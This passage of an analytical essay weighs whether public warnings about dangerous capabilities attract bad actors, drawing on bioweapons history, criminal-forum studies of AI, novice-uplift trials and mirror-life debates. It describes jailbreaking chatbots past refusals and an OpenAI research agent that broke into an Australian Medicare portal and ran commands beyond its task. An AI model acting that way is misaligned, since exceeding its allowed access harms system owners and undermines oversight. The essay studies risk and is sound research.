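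He also objected that officials spoke of terrorists as if they had the abilities of states. Officials continued to do this after al-Qaeda's laboratory was gone. When British police arrested a group of men in London in January 2003, the authorities announced that they had found traces of the poison ricin. Salama and Hansell recount in *Does Intent Equal Capability?* that laboratory tests showed the first reading had been a false positive, and that the men's instructions were copies of pages from a website in California. A jury acquitted four of the men in 2005.

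Leitenberg argued that inflated predictions were worse than wrong because they "induced interest in BW [biological weapons] in the wrong audiences." The obvious evidence for this is Zawahiri's message, so the criticism isn't a second, independent case. But it does expose a gap in Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information, because the information that drew Zawahiri's attention included the false claim that the weapons were easy to make. An accurate warning would have mentioned that richer groups had failed to make them, and it might have put him off.

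Al-Qaeda's start-up budget for the project was $4,000, which took almost nothing away from the attacks of September 2001. This weakens the argument that the exaggeration protected people by sending the group after a weapon it couldn't build.

The American government had more control over equipment than ideas, but it was careless with equipment. Leitenberg describes an official 2003 audit which found that the Defense Department had been selling surplus laboratory equipment, suitable for making biological agents, for about ten cents on the dollar. Middlemen resold some of it to buyers in countries including Malaysia and Egypt. The audited sales began in October 1999, while Cohen was still in office.

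### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had money and recruits with degrees. As a religious organisation, it was exempt from taxes and protected from state interference under Japanese law. From 1990 to 1994 it tried to produce two biological agents. In the summer of 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the top of a Tokyo building, but they had only a harmless vaccine strain and had prepared it badly. Leitenberg concludes that the cult never obtained virulent strains and apparently couldn't work successfully even with the strains it had. It did make nerve gas, which specialists generally consider easier, and used it in 1994 and 1995.

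The cult's interest probably did not come from American warnings. It began its biological work seven years before Cohen's broadcast, when officials in Washington were only starting to talk about bioterrorism. The usual account is that its leader, Shoko Asahara, already prophesied an apocalypse and turned to mass killing after his candidates lost badly in Japan's general election of February 1990. A follower with graduate training in biology directed the work. This fits the case studies by John Parachini, a terrorism researcher whom Leitenberg cites. Parachini found that a group's choice of such weapons depended mostly on its leaders' outlook, the constraints on them, and their opportunities and technical skill.

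A group can thus think of using biological weapons without anyone drawing its attention to them, which limits what silence could have achieved. If Tenet was right about al-Qaeda, the cult then publicised the idea far more effectively than a defence secretary could.

### Szilard's cobalt bomb

People who discuss attention hazards sometimes add a case from the top tier. The physicist Leo Szilard had been unusually careful with dangerous ideas. He asked the British government to keep his 1934 patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret, and he later urged other physicists not to publish their work on fission. A Soviet physicist noticed the resulting silence. But on 26 February 1950, Szilard described on the radio a cobalt bomb that could produce enough fallout to end human life. He wanted listeners to understand how close the technology had come to making such a bomb possible, and wasn't proposing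 that anyone build it.

The evidence is poor for the common story that the US Air Force then asked for such weapons and seriously investigated them. Wikipedia has carried the claim with a "citation needed" tag, and people repeat it without naming a document. Even if the Air Force did ask, Szilard's broadcast may not have prompted the request, because the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project, had already discussed radioactive material as a poison weapon. No state has deployed a cobalt bomb, as far as outsiders know. A weapon that would kill everyone, including its owner, is of little military use, so a warning about it gave governments little reason to want it. Until someone produces the Air Force's request, the cobalt bomb is weak evidence that Szilard's warning attracted anyone to the weapon.

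### What a group tries and what it achieves

Attention influenced what al-Qaeda tried, but its results depended on skill and materials. In the formula for added harm, the warnings raised the chance that the group would respond, but its chance of success stayed close to zero. In the Los Angeles Times article *Al Qaeda is said to focus again on WMD*, Parachini says that the industrial equipment is hard to assemble and that people with the expertise are hard to find. States have had the same trouble. Leitenberg notes that between 1971 and 1978 Iraq, with a government's resources, failed to produce a chemical weapon and made no better progress in its biological programme.

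The exceptions also support the distinction. In autumn 2001 someone posted professionally prepared anthrax to American politicians and journalists. Leitenberg wrote in 2005, when the case was still open, that the sender probably came from the US government's biodefence programme, and the FBI later blamed a scientist at an army laboratory. Such a scientist needed no public warning to learn about anthrax and had the training and access that al-Qaeda had tried and failed to get.

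This is reassuring only while the skill remains scarce. Al-Qaeda stayed interested in these weapons long after its laboratory was gone. Harmouch lists books by its senior figures, published in 2022 and 2023, that urge followers to acquire weapons of mass destruction, and she quotes its commentary on how much disruption COVID-19 had caused. She argues that new sanctuaries and cheaper technology, including AI, have brought such weapons within reach. Her evidence about what the group wants is much stronger than her evidence about what it can do. In 2001 bin Laden claimed to have chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent, but the Jamestown Foundation points out that neither programme was advanced enough to provide one. Old documents can't show whether AI assistance now supplies the missing skill, so that has to be tested by experiment.

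These cases also can't show how often a warning attracts a group like al-Qaeda. Historians have Zawahiri's explanation because the United States invaded Afghanistan, a looter took the computer that held it, and a reporter bought the computer. A militant who heard Cohen's broadcast and wasn't interested had no reason to write a memo about it. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka are a partial exception. They were innovative and recruited graduates, as al-Qaeda and Aum did, but Leitenberg reports that they showed no interest in biological weapons. He doesn't say whether they had paid any attention to the American warnings.

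Leitenberg also describes two collections, with 28 case studies in all, of groups and individuals who had made or used chemical or biological agents or been accused of doing so. Researchers found that several of the most frequently cited cases had never happened. Even a perfect collection would leave out groups that took up the idea but gave up unnoticed, and groups that ignored it, so it could make warnings look either safer or more dangerous than they are.

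## What attack data and experiments show about overlooked capabilities

Weapons histories mostly leave out people who heard of an idea and did nothing with it. Criminal forums are more informative because members discuss tools that disappointed them as well as tools that worked, and researchers can read years of these conversations. The posts help show whether lower-tier actors overlook things AI can already do, and whether noticing a capability leads anyone to use it.

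### What fraudsters say about AI

Dread is a dark-web forum modelled on Reddit, where users exchange advice on fraud but buy and sell elsewhere. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected about 373,000 posts and comments from nine of its fraud communities, written by 50,761 accounts between February 2018 and January 2026. They searched these for 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and the names of chatbots marketed to criminals. Only 1,102 posts and comments (0.30 per cent) contained any of them.

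The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew attention to AI on the site. The researchers found 83 mentions in the 58 months before the release and 1,019 afterwards. But 62 per cent of the mentions came from a single community, which discusses hacking. AI first came up in the banking community in May 2024, 18 months after the release, and in the money laundering community in February 2025, 27 months after it. By the end of the study, members had mentioned AI three times in the banking community and five times in the money laundering community.

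These delays suggest that people overlooked the capability, but both communities are small, so a late first mention could be due to chance. If three mentions fell at random over the period after ChatGPT's release, the first would come 18 months in or later about one time in seven. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 27-month wait, unless all five mentions came from one conversation.

Information may also spread poorly between these communities. About 72 per cent of accounts posted about only one stage of fraud, such as stealing card details or forging documents. Of the 2,065 accounts that posted in the banking community, 539 also posted in the hacking community, where most of the discussion of AI took place. About 890 would be expected by chance, given how many communities each user posted in. People can read without posting, so the overlap in readers is probably larger, but a fraudster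 who specialises in banks could easily have missed what the hackers were discussing.

The replies show something like saturation on a small scale. In the communities that deal in stolen cards, where AI rarely came up, posts about it drew a median of eight comments, against four for other posts. In the hacking community, where AI came up constantly, they drew no more comments than other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues interpret this as a response to novelty. The card result rests on only 29 posts, but it fits the idea that a message adds the most attention where few people have raised the subject before.

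These counts cover only mentions, and a fraudster can write emails with ChatGPT without telling anyone. The same paper cites FBI figures for 2025 of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud, with losses above $893 million. Those losses are about a twentieth of the $16.6 billion that Americans lost to all cyber-enabled crime in 2024. Victims can't always tell whether a swindler used AI, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Either way, some people are using AI for fraud, and the scarcity of mentions in Dread's banking community doesn't prove that bank fraudsters have overlooked it.

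### Wide interest, little use

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked at many more forums in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. They used CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from the cybercrime underground, and collected 97,895 threads that began between ChatGPT's release and December 2025 and contained words associated with AI. They later extended the collection to July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. Their search words included "model" and "prompt", so many of these threads have little to do with AI. They read about 3,200 threads from the first set closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

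Members of these forums already knew about AI in general. They speculated about the future of AI-driven crime, argued over whether using AI was lazy, and asked for free access to "Dark AI", a name for chatbots that supposedly have no safety limits. The press and security companies publicised these products heavily, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used them successfully to learn to hack or to build working tools. This suggests that attention alone was not enough to produce a wave of newly capable criminals. People who claimed to have developed one much-reported product took it off the market, complained about the press coverage and admitted that anyone could get the same results by "jailbreaking" ChatGPT, or tricking it into ignoring its safety rules.

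Discussion of deepfakes in commercial fraud followed a similar pattern. Members were interested, but they were mostly responding to stories in the security press, and their comments stayed speculative. Public warnings therefore reach this audience, but most of those who discuss them openly seem not to act on them.

One reason is that beginners could already copy working scripts from the forums, as most cybercrime does, so they gained little from asking a chatbot to write new ones. AI-written code also contained mistakes that only people with some skill could find and correct. The members who benefited were mostly those who could already program, and they often used AI for their day jobs or hobbies. Many beginners had also joined for the company of other hackers, which a chatbot couldn't give them. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, AI hadn't yet moved these beginners into the "Goldilocks zone",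 where people can use knowledge that they couldn't have discovered themselves.

Members did adopt AI where they already needed large amounts of text or pictures. They used it to fill spam websites, run fake social media accounts and keep up romance scams. By the second quarter of 2023, one member was selling fake nude images for a dollar each. Some spam website operators turned to AI because they were losing money. They blamed chatbots and Google's AI summaries for taking their visitors, and tried to make up for it by producing more pages. Their losses gave them a reason to look for a new tool, so they didn't need a warning to think of AI.

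The timing of later adoption also suggests that warnings had little effect on it. From January 2026, large numbers of members began using Anthropic's Claude for programming, at about the same time as legitimate software companies did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it without expertise. Others announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

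The best candidate for an overlooked capability is automating the routine administration of a criminal business. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using AI agents for this on the forums they studied, although existing tools could in theory have automated much of the work. They would have expected to see guides or a market for such services. By mid-2026, some members were discussing agents for dull administrative and maintenance work. It isn't possible to tell from the forums whether a warning, an advertisement or a friend's example prompted them.

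Open forums also give a partial view of crime because they leave out invitation-only groups and professional gangs. As one forum member pointed out, a person with a profitable method has reason to keep it private. Hughes and colleagues reply that a breakthrough would normally lead somebody to sell tools or lessons on the forums. That is persuasive for a method that many people could use, but less so for one that a single gang keeps secret.

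Both forum studies also concern people who mostly want money. Fraudsters give up on a tool when the earnings don't justify the effort, so their lack of interest is only weak evidence about terrorists, who might accept years of wasted effort for one success.

### Why a rise in attacks would not measure attention

Software flaws seem to offer a cleaner test than forum talk because each has a publication date, and security companies can count attacks before and after it. A sharp rise in attacks may not be due to publicity alone, though, because publication has several other effects at the same time, and most of them would make the effect of attention look larger than it is.

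The announcement of a flaw usually includes technical detail, which makes it a data hazard as well as an attention hazard. Even a vague announcement may come with a patch, and an attacker can compare the patched program with the old one to see what changed. Shevlane and Dafoe add that a publication without practical tools often leads other people to make it easier to apply. Attacks a few months later may therefore result more from a free tool that someone else released than from the original announcement.

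Part of any increase in recorded attacks would come from better detection, because defenders who know what an attack looks like can recognise cases they would have missed before. Attackers also have a reason to hurry, since each customer who installs the patch is one fewer target. A burst of attacks might therefore include many that would have happened later anyway.

Concluding from a small rise that publicity is harmless would be just as risky. Attackers often know of a software flaw before it is published, so the news helps them less. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that finding such a flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. In a field where attackers know less, the same publicity could help them more, and it could also help defenders less. Some viruses, such as HIV, have resisted every attempt at a vaccine, and in 2020 owners of oil facilities had no cheap and effective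 defence against drones.

A better comparison would use flaws that have been public for, say, a year, with both a patch and a working attack tool available throughout. Suppose a newspaper then runs a prominent story about one of these flaws and, like the front-page report about the bicycle lock, the story adds no technical information. Researchers could compare attacks on that flaw with attacks on similar flaws that got no coverage. They would still have to rule out the possibility that the journalist wrote the story because attacks were already increasing.

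### Novices with an assigned task

Most people who visit a criminal forum don't persist. On Dread, accounts outside the most wide-ranging 9 per cent typically posted twice and stopped within a day. Researchers can get around this by choosing a task and paying people to work on it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did so with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The participants tried to complete five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions.

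The researchers gave participants safety training and the goal of each task, but no instructions for doing it. Participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that usually block dangerous requests, so the trial didn't test those safeguards.

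Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks. With so few completions, the trial was too small to show that AI is useless to novices. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

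The AI group did better on some smaller measures. When growing living cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, though this difference could still be chance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of them. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62. Even the top of that range is far below the tenfold rise in q, the chance of success, assumed in the earlier worked example.

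The estimate applies to models from mid-2025 and to people with four hours of training in using them. It also leaves out some of the hardest parts of a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants never had to combine the separate tasks. A novice acting alone would face obstacles that might make AI's advice either more valuable or irrelevant.

Everyone in the trial had the same assignment, so it measured how well people carried out a project they had been given. It can't show how many of the 153 would have thought of such a project themselves, or taken it up after hearing a warning. Attention and execution are separate, since a group can pay attention to a weapon for years and still fail to make it, as al-Qaeda did.

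Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it was helping. Early excitement on the criminal forums gave way to scepticism in much the same way. Publicity may therefore attract some people to AI who then give up once they have used it.

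Novices gain far more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments a range of difficult problems, from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks that could take up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that both groups attempted. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

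The gap between these results and Hong's suggests that novices gain knowledge from AI much more readily than laboratory skill. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn such skills better from a demonstration than from text, which would explain the popularity of YouTube. Attention may matter more for misuse that needs only a computer, because it requires no laboratory skill and an idea is therefore easier to carry out.

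The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of a capability they already had. In such cases, advice on how to use a tool could add more risk than the news that it exists. The evidence for this is mixed. In Hong's trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, but neither uploading more images nor using AI more heavily predicted success at growing cells.

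### Chatbots as a source of ideas

In the studies by Hong's and Zhang's teams, the researchers decided what participants should work on. An earlier classroom exercise let chatbots influence that choice. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an MIT class in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. When asked about likely causes of future pandemics, the chatbots suggested four viruses across the groups, two of which came up in every group. They also suggested which candidates were most likely to spread.

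This is close to the ready-made ranking that Bostrom feared an adversary would get from listening to defenders. But the exercise is weak evidence of how much chatbots add. It had no comparison group with only a search engine, and the instructors had asked the students to look for dangerous options. The students had also heard experts talk about biological risks earlier in the course. Soice and colleagues note that specialists already considered all four viruses among the most threatening, so the chatbots were repeating published expert opinion rather than identifying an overlooked danger.

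That still creates a problem for people who publish warnings. Until recently, a warning that nobody read could do little harm. Now anyone who asks the right question can get it from a language model trained on it. The bicycle thief doesn't need a front-page story about the flaw if he can ask a chatbot trained on the old hobbyists' newsletter. Soice and colleagues proposed that developers leave the most dangerous papers out of the training data. They estimated that removing less than 1 per cent of the publications in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk.

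They also had to decide whether to publish their own findings. They thought the risk tolerable because the viruses a non-scientist might obtain were unlikely to cause a pandemic, even if released on purpose. They were certain that one of the four would cause a pandemic if released, but judged it too difficult for a non-scientist to make. They thought the chatbots fell short mainly because the public didn't yet know of a more suitable virus, and that the safeguards made little difference. If they were right, publicly identifying a more dangerous virus would add more risk than it did before chatbots, because a model could help with some of the steps that follow.

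The safeguards were poor in 2023. The chatbots answered most questions freely. Two of the groups got past occasional refusals with tricks they found online, and the third met no refusals. The evidence about what has happened since is mixed. Participants in Zhang's study mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and 89.6 per cent of them reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses. But since late 2024, members of criminal forums have complained that new jailbreaks are hard to find and usually stop working within a week. By 2026 the methods had become more elaborate, which Hughes and colleagues take as a sign that the companies' countermeasures were working fairly well.

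The difference probably comes partly from what people asked for. Zhang's participants wanted answers to test questions in biology, many of which a student might ask for innocent reasons. Forum members often asked openly for help with a crime, which companies can recognise and block more easily. Some turned to models they could run on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because the company can't update the model. Hughes and his co-authors describe these models as generally slower and much less useful.

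Refusals are better at withholding instructions than at hiding an idea. If a chatbot discusses many possible dangers but refuses to discuss one, the user may conclude that the refused one is the one to investigate. A developer can reduce this risk by having the chatbot refuse a broader range of questions, but this turns away more people with legitimate reasons to ask.

Some people already let chatbots choose their next project. One forum member's guide to making money from quickly written e-books advises anyone short of ideas to ask ChatGPT which subjects are popular. Someone could likewise ask which crimes pay best. But chatbots are less helpful to people who don't know what they want. Hughes and his co-authors used a language model to select forum threads, and it mostly found long discussions of the subject they had named. A random sample turned up other, more common uses of AI that the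 model had missed entirely. They concluded that, for their project, such tools could largely give people only "what you already know to ask for".

Chatbots have therefore probably taken over part of the role of public warnings. Someone who has decided to do harm and is comparing methods, as Zawahiri was in 1999, could now ask a chatbot to compare them, and might get an answer. Public warnings can also reach people who weren't looking for anything, which chatbots do much less because they wait for questions. Outside the AI companies, which can see what their users ask, nobody knows how often malicious people use chatbots this way.

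### A harmless test of attention

A trial of attention would reverse Hong's design by giving all participants the same information and tools and varying only what the researchers pointed out to them. Researchers couldn't ethically run this trial with real weapons or crimes, but they could run it with a game.

Suppose several hundred people play an invented trading game for small cash prizes. Every player gets the same long rulebook, which contains ten loopholes that let one player take points from another. Halfway through, the organisers randomly divide the players into three groups. The unwarned group hears nothing. The warned group gets a notice that the organisers are worried about the rule on a certain page. The instructed group gets the same notice with directions for exploiting the rule.

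Since the loophole was in the rulebook from the start, any difference between the unwarned and warned groups would measure the effect of attention. The difference between the warned and instructed groups would measure the effect of detail, which is hard to separate from the effect of attention in studies of software flaws. The organisers would record attempts and successes separately, because after a notice many people might try something that few can do. Some players would have exploited the loophole before the notice went out, and changes in their behaviour would show whether a warning makes people who already know of an option pursue it harder or drop it.

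Half of each group could also have an AI assistant. The notice would make less difference to the players with an assistant if it often pointed out the loophole unprompted, and more if it mainly helped people exploit a loophole they already knew about. The organisers should run many separate games and choose the loophole at random each time, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually tempting rule and players in different groups can't tell each other about the loophole.

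The trial would need to be larger than Hong's. If 20 per cent of unwarned players tried the loophole and a notice raised that to 30 per cent, the organisers would need about 300 players in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more players to test whether the effect changes with AI. They should run a small pilot first, because Hong's team lost much of its statistical power by overestimating how many people would succeed.

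A player who exploits a loophole doesn't risk prison or hurt anyone, so the game would probably overestimate how many people would commit a real crime after a warning about it. It also couldn't reproduce the motives of the rare person who wants to kill strangers. It would be more useful for comparing the effects of drawing attention to a loophole and giving details about it, or for comparing players who have AI with players who don't.

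Archived posts on criminal forums are dated, so researchers could count discussions of a particular kind of attack before and after a prominent announcement, such as Anthropic's about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and compare them with discussions of attacks that the announcement didn't mention. This would show whether the publicity changed what criminals talked about. Researchers would also need victims' records to find out whether it affected the attacks themselves.

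## What silence has cost, and how specialists weigh it

The studies of criminal forums and novices looked for harm from speaking. Harm from silence is harder to find, because nobody records the repairs that a warning would have prompted. The formula for added harm counted only one benefit of speaking, the share of attacks that warned defenders foil. It left out the benefit of warning people who mean no harm and would stop what they were doing if they understood it.

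### Scientists who didn't know the danger

All known life builds its proteins mainly from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the mirror images of these molecules. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which can last longer as drugs because the body's enzymes don't easily break them down. A mirror cell might one day produce them cheaply.

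In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 co-authors argued that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, in the *Science* article *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* and a technical report of about 300 pages. Much of the immune system might fail to recognise such a bacterium, for the same reason that enzymes struggle with mirror molecules. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and few natural viruses or predators would limit its numbers. They thought building one was at least a decade away.

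The idea had been public since at least 2010, when *Wired* ran an article about mirror cells with a headline warning that they could kill everyone. But few people had thought hard about the danger since then, and the technical report's co-authors conceded that publishing it "inevitably draws attention" to the threat.

They argued for publishing anyway because well-meaning scientists were the most likely to make the first mirror bacterium, and many of them saw no danger in it. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up once she understood the risk. Without a warning, such scientists would also have kept publishing the intermediate steps, and a terrorist could eventually have completed the last few. In 2024 a terrorist could do little with the warning, because the work still required a large, well-funded laboratory and several inventions that nobody had made. Scientists could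 also give up the goal more easily before they had built careers and companies on it.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Australian government had reasoned in much the same way in 2001. Researchers trying to control mouse populations had added a gene to the mousepox virus and found that the modified virus killed even vaccinated mice. Someone might use the same method on smallpox, but the government thought it safer to publish, largely because another group might otherwise add such a gene to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Some critics thought the mousepox paper only endangered people, while some experts thought it was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

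The warning about mirror bacteria had some visible effects. In February 2025 participants at a biotechnology meeting at Asilomar, in California, called on scientists not to create mirror life unless new research showed it would be safe. Researchers and funders met again that year in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. None of these steps is a legally binding ban, so restraint still depends largely on scientists and their funders.

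It is less clear how much of this needed publicity. Adamala must have changed her mind before she signed the article, so the best-documented change of course came from private conversation. But private conversation would have missed laboratories that the group didn't know about and students who hadn't yet chosen a subject.

Some scientists think the alarm is premature. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in Hangzhou makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror organism is very far off and that fear of one could hold back useful work on molecules. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas compared a ban to forbidding the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. If they are right, the warning did less good than its supporters hope and may deprive patients of some drugs, but the attention hazard was also smaller because there was less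 for anyone to misuse.

Banning a weapon can draw attention to its potential. Lewis and his co-authors cite evidence that when other countries renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that Western powers thought them useful and started its own programme. A moratorium on mirror bacteria could likewise lead a government to think they would be useful as a weapon. But the government couldn't aim the bacteria or call them back, so, as with the cobalt bomb, it would have little reason to start a programme.

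The mirror-life case is also a limited guide to AI because the incentives differ. A mirror bacterium offers its maker little that single mirror molecules don't, so a scientist who heeds the warning loses little besides a research goal. AGI would be worth a fortune, and Musk and Altman, who took the warnings about AI seriously, responded by starting OpenAI to build it.

### Twenty-nine days

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research public spending on medicine. According to emails and text messages tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from one agency, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.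 It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The portal was an old system that held aggregate figures.

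OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the day of the break-in. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of past runs. The company therefore knew about the break-in for at least 29 days before it told the agency, and was apparently unaware of it for most or all of the other 55. Services Australia hadn't noticed the intruder either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI explained the delay by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

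The agency's response time is the best guide to the effect of the 29-day delay. The email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that attracted hoaxes, so nobody opened it for almost 36 hours. Even so, staff were strengthening the system's security by 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day. At the same pace, they would have started work by about 16 August if the email had been sent on 12 August. The delay left the flaw open for roughly four more weeks. It also postponed the forensic investigation, and with it any check for similar weaknesses elsewhere in government.

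No other use of the hole during those weeks has come to light. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By that standard 29 days is a long time, but the comparison isn't quite fair, since OpenAI may have been the only party that knew of this flaw. A better reason to hurry is that the agent found the hole while looking for health statistics, and somebody else's agent could have found it the same way.

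OpenAI could have told Services Australia privately in August. The agency owned the portal and could repair it, so a private email would have carried almost no attention hazard, whereas a public announcement then would have pointed hackers to an unrepaired government server. The tabled messages show that officials in Canberra also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The public heard about it only on 24 September, nine days after the agency had confirmed the flaw.

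OpenAI's rules on publication don't explain the delay in telling the agency. On 16 September the company published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports that didn't appear to mention the Australian case. The framework puts incidents that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track". Tom's Hardware suggests the company allows this delay for security reasons, which makes sense for a public post about an unrepaired flaw but not for an email to the victim. When Marles met Altman about a week before the email arrived, the government had received no formal notice.

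Companies also have less respectable reasons to keep quiet. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters had written about it. Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It then said that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for such reports, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. A company that keeps quiet out of embarrassment can easily claim to be worried about hazards, and outsiders have little way to tell the real reason.

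Australia now plans to reduce that discretion. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and promised a new regulator. The recommendation on compulsory reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider" it, though the Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents it as settled. According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament that they would welcome such a duty, and admitted that they currently decide for themselves whether to report. The government didn't release the review's findings.

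Silence can also prolong a false alarm. In 2013 researchers described what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise, so they withheld its genetic sequence. Lewis and his co-authors point out that this limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually obtained the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

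### What Flyorov read in the journals

Silence can give information away if people notice it. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium sometimes splits without an outside trigger, and they announced it in an American journal. Early in 1942 Flyorov looked through the foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh. He found no response to his discovery and no new papers on fission, although the subject had recently excited physicists. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

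Spies mattered far more than Flyorov's letter. By the autumn of 1941 Soviet intelligence in London had obtained the conclusions of a secret British study which found that a uranium bomb was feasible, whereas Flyorov could infer only that a project existed. Stalin's government authorised new work on uranium in September 1942. The physicist Igor Kurchatov read the stolen material the following March and thought it enormously valuable. Flyorov's letter may have helped, since Soviet officials half suspected that the intelligence was a trick and he had reached the same conclusion by himself. But the Soviet Union would very probably have started its project without him.

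That small loss has to be weighed against whatever the secrecy achieved. Szilard began his campaign in February 1939, when he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to hold back results on whether a splitting uranium atom releases spare neutrons, which could split other atoms and so make a chain reaction possible. Joliot-Curie refused. His team published its results in March and an estimate of the number of neutrons in April. Within days of the April paper, two groups of German physicists wrote to their government about uranium.

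The campaign was more successful the following year. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for a reactor. The American physicist Gregory Breit arranged for journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. If he had seen Fermi's measurement, he would have known that something was wrong. The German project relied on heavy water instead of graphite, although heavy water was scarce and came mainly from a single plant in Norway.

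Historians disagree about how much Szilard's secrecy campaign delayed the Germans. Some German physicists suspected impurities in the graphite, but army officials apparently thought that purer graphite would cost too much. The project also never received nearly enough money to build a bomb. The campaign probably did more good than harm, but mostly by withholding one number. The general idea of a chain reaction had already become public in 1939.

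Flyorov could notice the silence because physicists had been publishing freely until shortly before. Lewis and colleagues point out that in biology, too, late attempts at secrecy can show bad actors which approaches experts consider dangerous. They describe the long dispute that began in 2011, when two teams made bird flu contagious between mammals and a government advisory board recommended against publishing the work. Whatever information the board protected, anyone following the dispute could learn what kind of experiment had alarmed it. AI companies publish so much that rivals would notice if one of them suddenly stopped discussing a promising line of research.

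### How biosecurity experts divide

Biosecurity specialists have argued about attention hazards for longer than most people in AI. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects 11 replies on managing dangerous information, drawn from interviews with more than a dozen experts who were at least mid-career, including officials, grantmakers and researchers. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address such risks, chose experts it considered trustworthy and established rather than sampling the field, so the number on each side doesn't show how common each view is among biosecurity experts.

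Four of the 11 clearly wanted more openness. One wanted public disclosure only when absolutely necessary. The other six mostly cared about whom to tell and in how much detail. One of them, for example, would give national security staff the facts, give other specialists something more general, and perhaps not mention deliberate misuse to the public.

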